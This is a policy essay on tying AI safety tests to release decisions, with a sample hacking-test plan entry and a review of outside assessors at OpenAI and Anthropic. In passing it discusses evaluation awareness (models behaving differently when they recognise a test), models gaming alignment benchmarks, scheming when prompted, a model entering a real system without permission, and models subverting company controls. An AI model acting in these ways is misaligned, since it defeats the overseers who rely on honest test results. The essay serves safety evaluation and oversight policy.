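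Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related case about the danger that people lose control of AI. Cotra thinks the science is too young for outsiders to spend most of their effort verifying companies' claims, and that they should investigate more freely, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding creative ways to test them. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this view, since the planned tests missed the model's worst behaviour and staff discovered it later by using the model.

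A company can meet much of the objection by reserving part of its testing budget for open-ended work. It can also write a general rule for surprises, since it can't write specific rules for dangers it hasn't thought of. For instance, if staff find that a model has entered a real system without permission, the rule could require them to tell a named person and stop every test with internet access until they know how it happened.

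How much to reserve is a matter of judgement. A company that knows little about how its new model behaves should probably reserve more than a company releasing a small update.

### Whether companies can state the rule in advance

Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, partly because its best tests kept changing. A rule that relied on ExploitBench, for example, would have been of little use by September 2026, because Astra had saturated it.

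Critics answer that flexibility removes the commitment. Mowshowitz wrote that the third version of Anthropic's policy rests on flexibility and "strong argument". Since Anthropic can also change the text whenever it likes, Mowshowitz concluded that the central principle is trust. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes the more modest proposal that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which "should be easy".

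Anthropic and its critics could both get most of what they want if companies wrote their rules later. Naming a test two years ahead is unwise, but a company can name one a week before running it, when staff have chosen the test and know roughly how capable the model is. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason, so that they can't choose the measure of success after seeing the data.

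Anthropic's jailbreak-finding system shows that a company can publicly commit to a test before running it. Anthropic had announced in advance that it would compare the system with its bug bounties, and the system passed ahead of a January 2027 deadline. This was an easier promise than a rule about releases, since no product had to wait for the result.

Anthropic has also revised its roadmap publicly. It moved the deadline for one security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff to work on broader improvements first. It later retired its goal for upholding Claude's constitution, and acknowledged that it hadn't tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended. Readers could see both changes because Anthropic had published its goals with dates. Companies could publish decision rules in the same way and depart from them when necessary, so long as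 they gave their reasons.

Rules are harder to write for misalignment. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A company can't choose a sensible cutoff without a settled test, but it can still decide what it will do without one. For example, it can refuse to let the model work unattended on the code that trains its successor.

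### Whether a known cutoff spoils the test

A company that knows the cutoff may train its model to pass. On a test of refusals or honesty, this makes the model look safer than it is. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. On a test of hacking ability, training for the test raises the score and brings stricter safeguards, so a company in a hurry has no reason to do it. It is tempted instead to test badly, perhaps by giving the model poor tools.

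Keeping the questions secret solves part of this problem. A developer could publish the cutoff and let an outside organisation hold the questions, so that staff know what score the model needs but can't train it on the test.

A secret test may still fail if the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong evidence of this in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

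Good results on behaviour tests are less reassuring when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A published cutoff isn't the main cause, because a model can recognise a test with or without one. Publication could make the problem slightly worse if a later model learned from its training data how badly it had to do to stay below the cutoff.

The company may also change its thresholds. Besides rewriting its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic updated the one for automated AI research between its February and August risk reports. Critics are right to worry about this, but they could only spot the changes because Anthropic had written the thresholds down. A company that rewrites a threshold could report its next model's results under both versions. If the two versions led to different conclusions, the company would have to explain why the new one was better.

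### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a test can prove a model is able to do at least what it did in the test, but can't prove that it is unable to do more, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its full ability.

Their best example is a hacking benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When researchers at Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A company that had cleared the model based on its first score would have badly underestimated its hacking ability.

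They are somewhat more hopeful about testing for misuse than for misalignment. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Testers may manage this if they can retrain the model or use a version without refusals, and if the company stops attackers from stealing the weights. A misaligned model might use abilities that no tester had drawn out, and it could do damage during training, before the final tests.

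If they are right, a high score could lead a company to strengthen its safeguards, but a low score could never justify weaker ones. That seems too strict for practical decisions, since a company doesn't need proof that a model is harmless. In the invented release decision, a negative result left a 1.4% chance that the model was dangerous, which was low enough for light safeguards. But calculating that figure meant assuming that the company knew how often its test missed dangerous models, and the GPT-4 Turbo example shows how wrong such an assumption can be.

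The objection therefore mainly affects what a good plan contains, and doesn't refute planning around decisions. If a rule lets a low score clear a model, it needs evidence that the test catches dangerous models. If staff can't get that evidence, they should take the precaution and spend the testing time on safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say tests can indicate the latest point at which someone must act.

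### Alarming results that nobody acts on

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht gives a political reason to connect tests to decisions. He argues that when companies keep releasing models alongside worrying test results, people get used to doing nothing about the results. Leicht wrote the essay when OpenAI's o1 was a current model and no country required models to pass specific tests before release.

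Leicht thinks that if testers' results show serious danger now, they should publicly demand that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, he thinks dramatic announcements about the current model are overblown. He believed the second was true at the time. He feared that opponents of regulation would later point out that testers had worried about o1, OpenAI had released it anyway and nothing terrible had happened.

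People also interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes after testers prompt it to pursue a goal above all else, worried readers conclude that it can scheme, and sceptical readers conclude that it did what it was told. This would be much harder to do if both sides had agreed beforehand what the result would mean.

Leicht wants test results to lead to a recommendation, from no release to release without limits. He also wants someone to say whether each result concerns the current model or the trend. Testers have good reasons to be cautious about making these recommendations, so a neutral body that combines the results could make them instead. Testers' job is to report what they observe, and a recommendation also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Some testers also share funders with groups that campaign for more testing, which already makes them easy to attack.

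OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that an alarming result can still have a large effect, but it is one example, and most of the bad results in Astra's system card led to no named change. Leicht's labels would take very little effort to add. If the AI Security Institute had marked its finding about Astra's attacks on simulated software projects as a warning about future models, for example, readers would have known not to expect OpenAI to withdraw Astra.

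### A sample plan entry for hacking

The table shows one entry in a plan that starts from a decision. It is an invented illustration, and no company has adopted it.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | How to release a new model that may be dangerously good at hacking |
| Options | Release to everyone with existing safeguards; release to vetted users only; hold until stronger safeguards pass their own test |
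| Test | 30 hardened systems with every known flaw fixed; the model gets 24 hours on each, with good tools and no human help |
| Rule | No systems taken over: release to everyone. One: vetted users only. Two or more: hold |
| Error rates | A model that can take over 10% of such systems has a 4% chance of general release. One that can take over 1% has a 26% chance of restriction or delay |
| Deadline | Two weeks before the planned release; if the result is late, hold |
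| Decider | The chief executive, who must publish the reasons for any departure from the rule within 30 days |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the test, or sooner if the model gets more training or much better tools |

A model with a 10% chance of taking over each system has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of failing on all 30. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that staff draw out the model's full ability. If poor tools halved its success rate to 5%, the chance of general release would rise to 21%. Staff should therefore first run the test on a model that they already know can break into such systems.

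Starting from the decision also saves work. Staff can stop testing as soon as the model takes over a second system, because no later result can change the decision. A model that succeeds half the time would reach that point after four systems on average. If the company will hold the model until stronger safeguards are ready anyway, as OpenAI might with a successor to Astra, staff can skip this test and work on the safeguards.

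The numbers are open to argument. Someone has to decide that a 10% success rate is dangerous and a 4% chance of missing it is acceptable, and security experts would object that 30 systems can't represent every target. But a company that releases a model without such an entry still makes these choices and just doesn't record them.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. Each test checks whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Anthropic notes that these tests inform major decisions, including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it gets.

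Anthropic's advice and the sample entry address different problems. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built, so the claim is only as sound as the tests. But even with excellent tests, a model can be safer than the last one and still not safe enough. One of Anthropic's examples is a user who asks about the right dose of a drug. A plan entry for that example would also state how many dangerous answers the company will tolerate and what it will do if the model gives more.

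In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety tests like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims those measurements support. Planners could answer both questions before running the test, then ask what they would do if the claims were true.

### Whether outsiders can check the link

To check whether a test changed a decision, an outsider needs to know the test's result and the company's reasons for the decision. Companies often publish too little about either. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that developers rarely test models both with and without safeguards, and that their results are often too vague to inform policy. It recommends that developers disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. This would help with the results but would not explain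 the companies' decisions.

The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November could learn more about those reasons. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the company's controls. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

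The fourth assessor is Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff will also see safety case documentation, which may show how OpenAI reasoned from its tests to a decision. But Transluce says it is studying the quality of the tests, and Apollo says it is studying how the models behave and whether OpenAI would detect that behaviour. Neither has said it will trace what OpenAI's leaders did with a result.

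The terms would make that difficult anyway. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. People mostly explain their decisions in meetings and messages, so these limits hide the reasons for a decision more than they hide a model's behaviour.

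OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, and he seems to be right.

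Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn from its report whether OpenAI was right to let staff use an unreleased model. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. An assessor could change a decision this way without the public finding out.

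Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI could give the findings more influence by stating beforehand which ones would make it pause a training run. It has instead published principles for the assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it mostly protects OpenAI if the finding is that the company ignored one of its own tests.

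Anthropic has more experience with outside reviews, but many of them came after the decision. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, more than a month after the model's system card. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of the report with METR and sent another version in early March, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report, it also expected changes to the public version. The reviews may well have improved Anthropic's arguments, but they came too late to affect the release.

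Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the public may never hear about the most critical ones.

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support independent evaluation, including who should pay for it.

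Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which should lead to more outside checks. Anthropic signed the accord and is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord.

Auditors usually check whether a company followed its rules, so they will have little to check if the rules are vague. Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before there are clear rules to audit against. Entries like the one for hacking would give auditors something specific to check. A company could give each entry to its auditor before the test, and after the decision the auditor could publish whether the company had followed it. Nobody would have to reveal the test questions. An auditor could still approve a company that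 followed a weak rule, which is why Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible and let other scientists judge it.

The EU's AI Office could do something similar for every developer that sells in Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026, but could compel them after that date. It could use this power to ask developers which tests they ran on a model, which they considered and left out, and which decision each test informed. It could then publish the answers without the details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see whether a company had dropped a test just before releasing a model that was likely to fail it.
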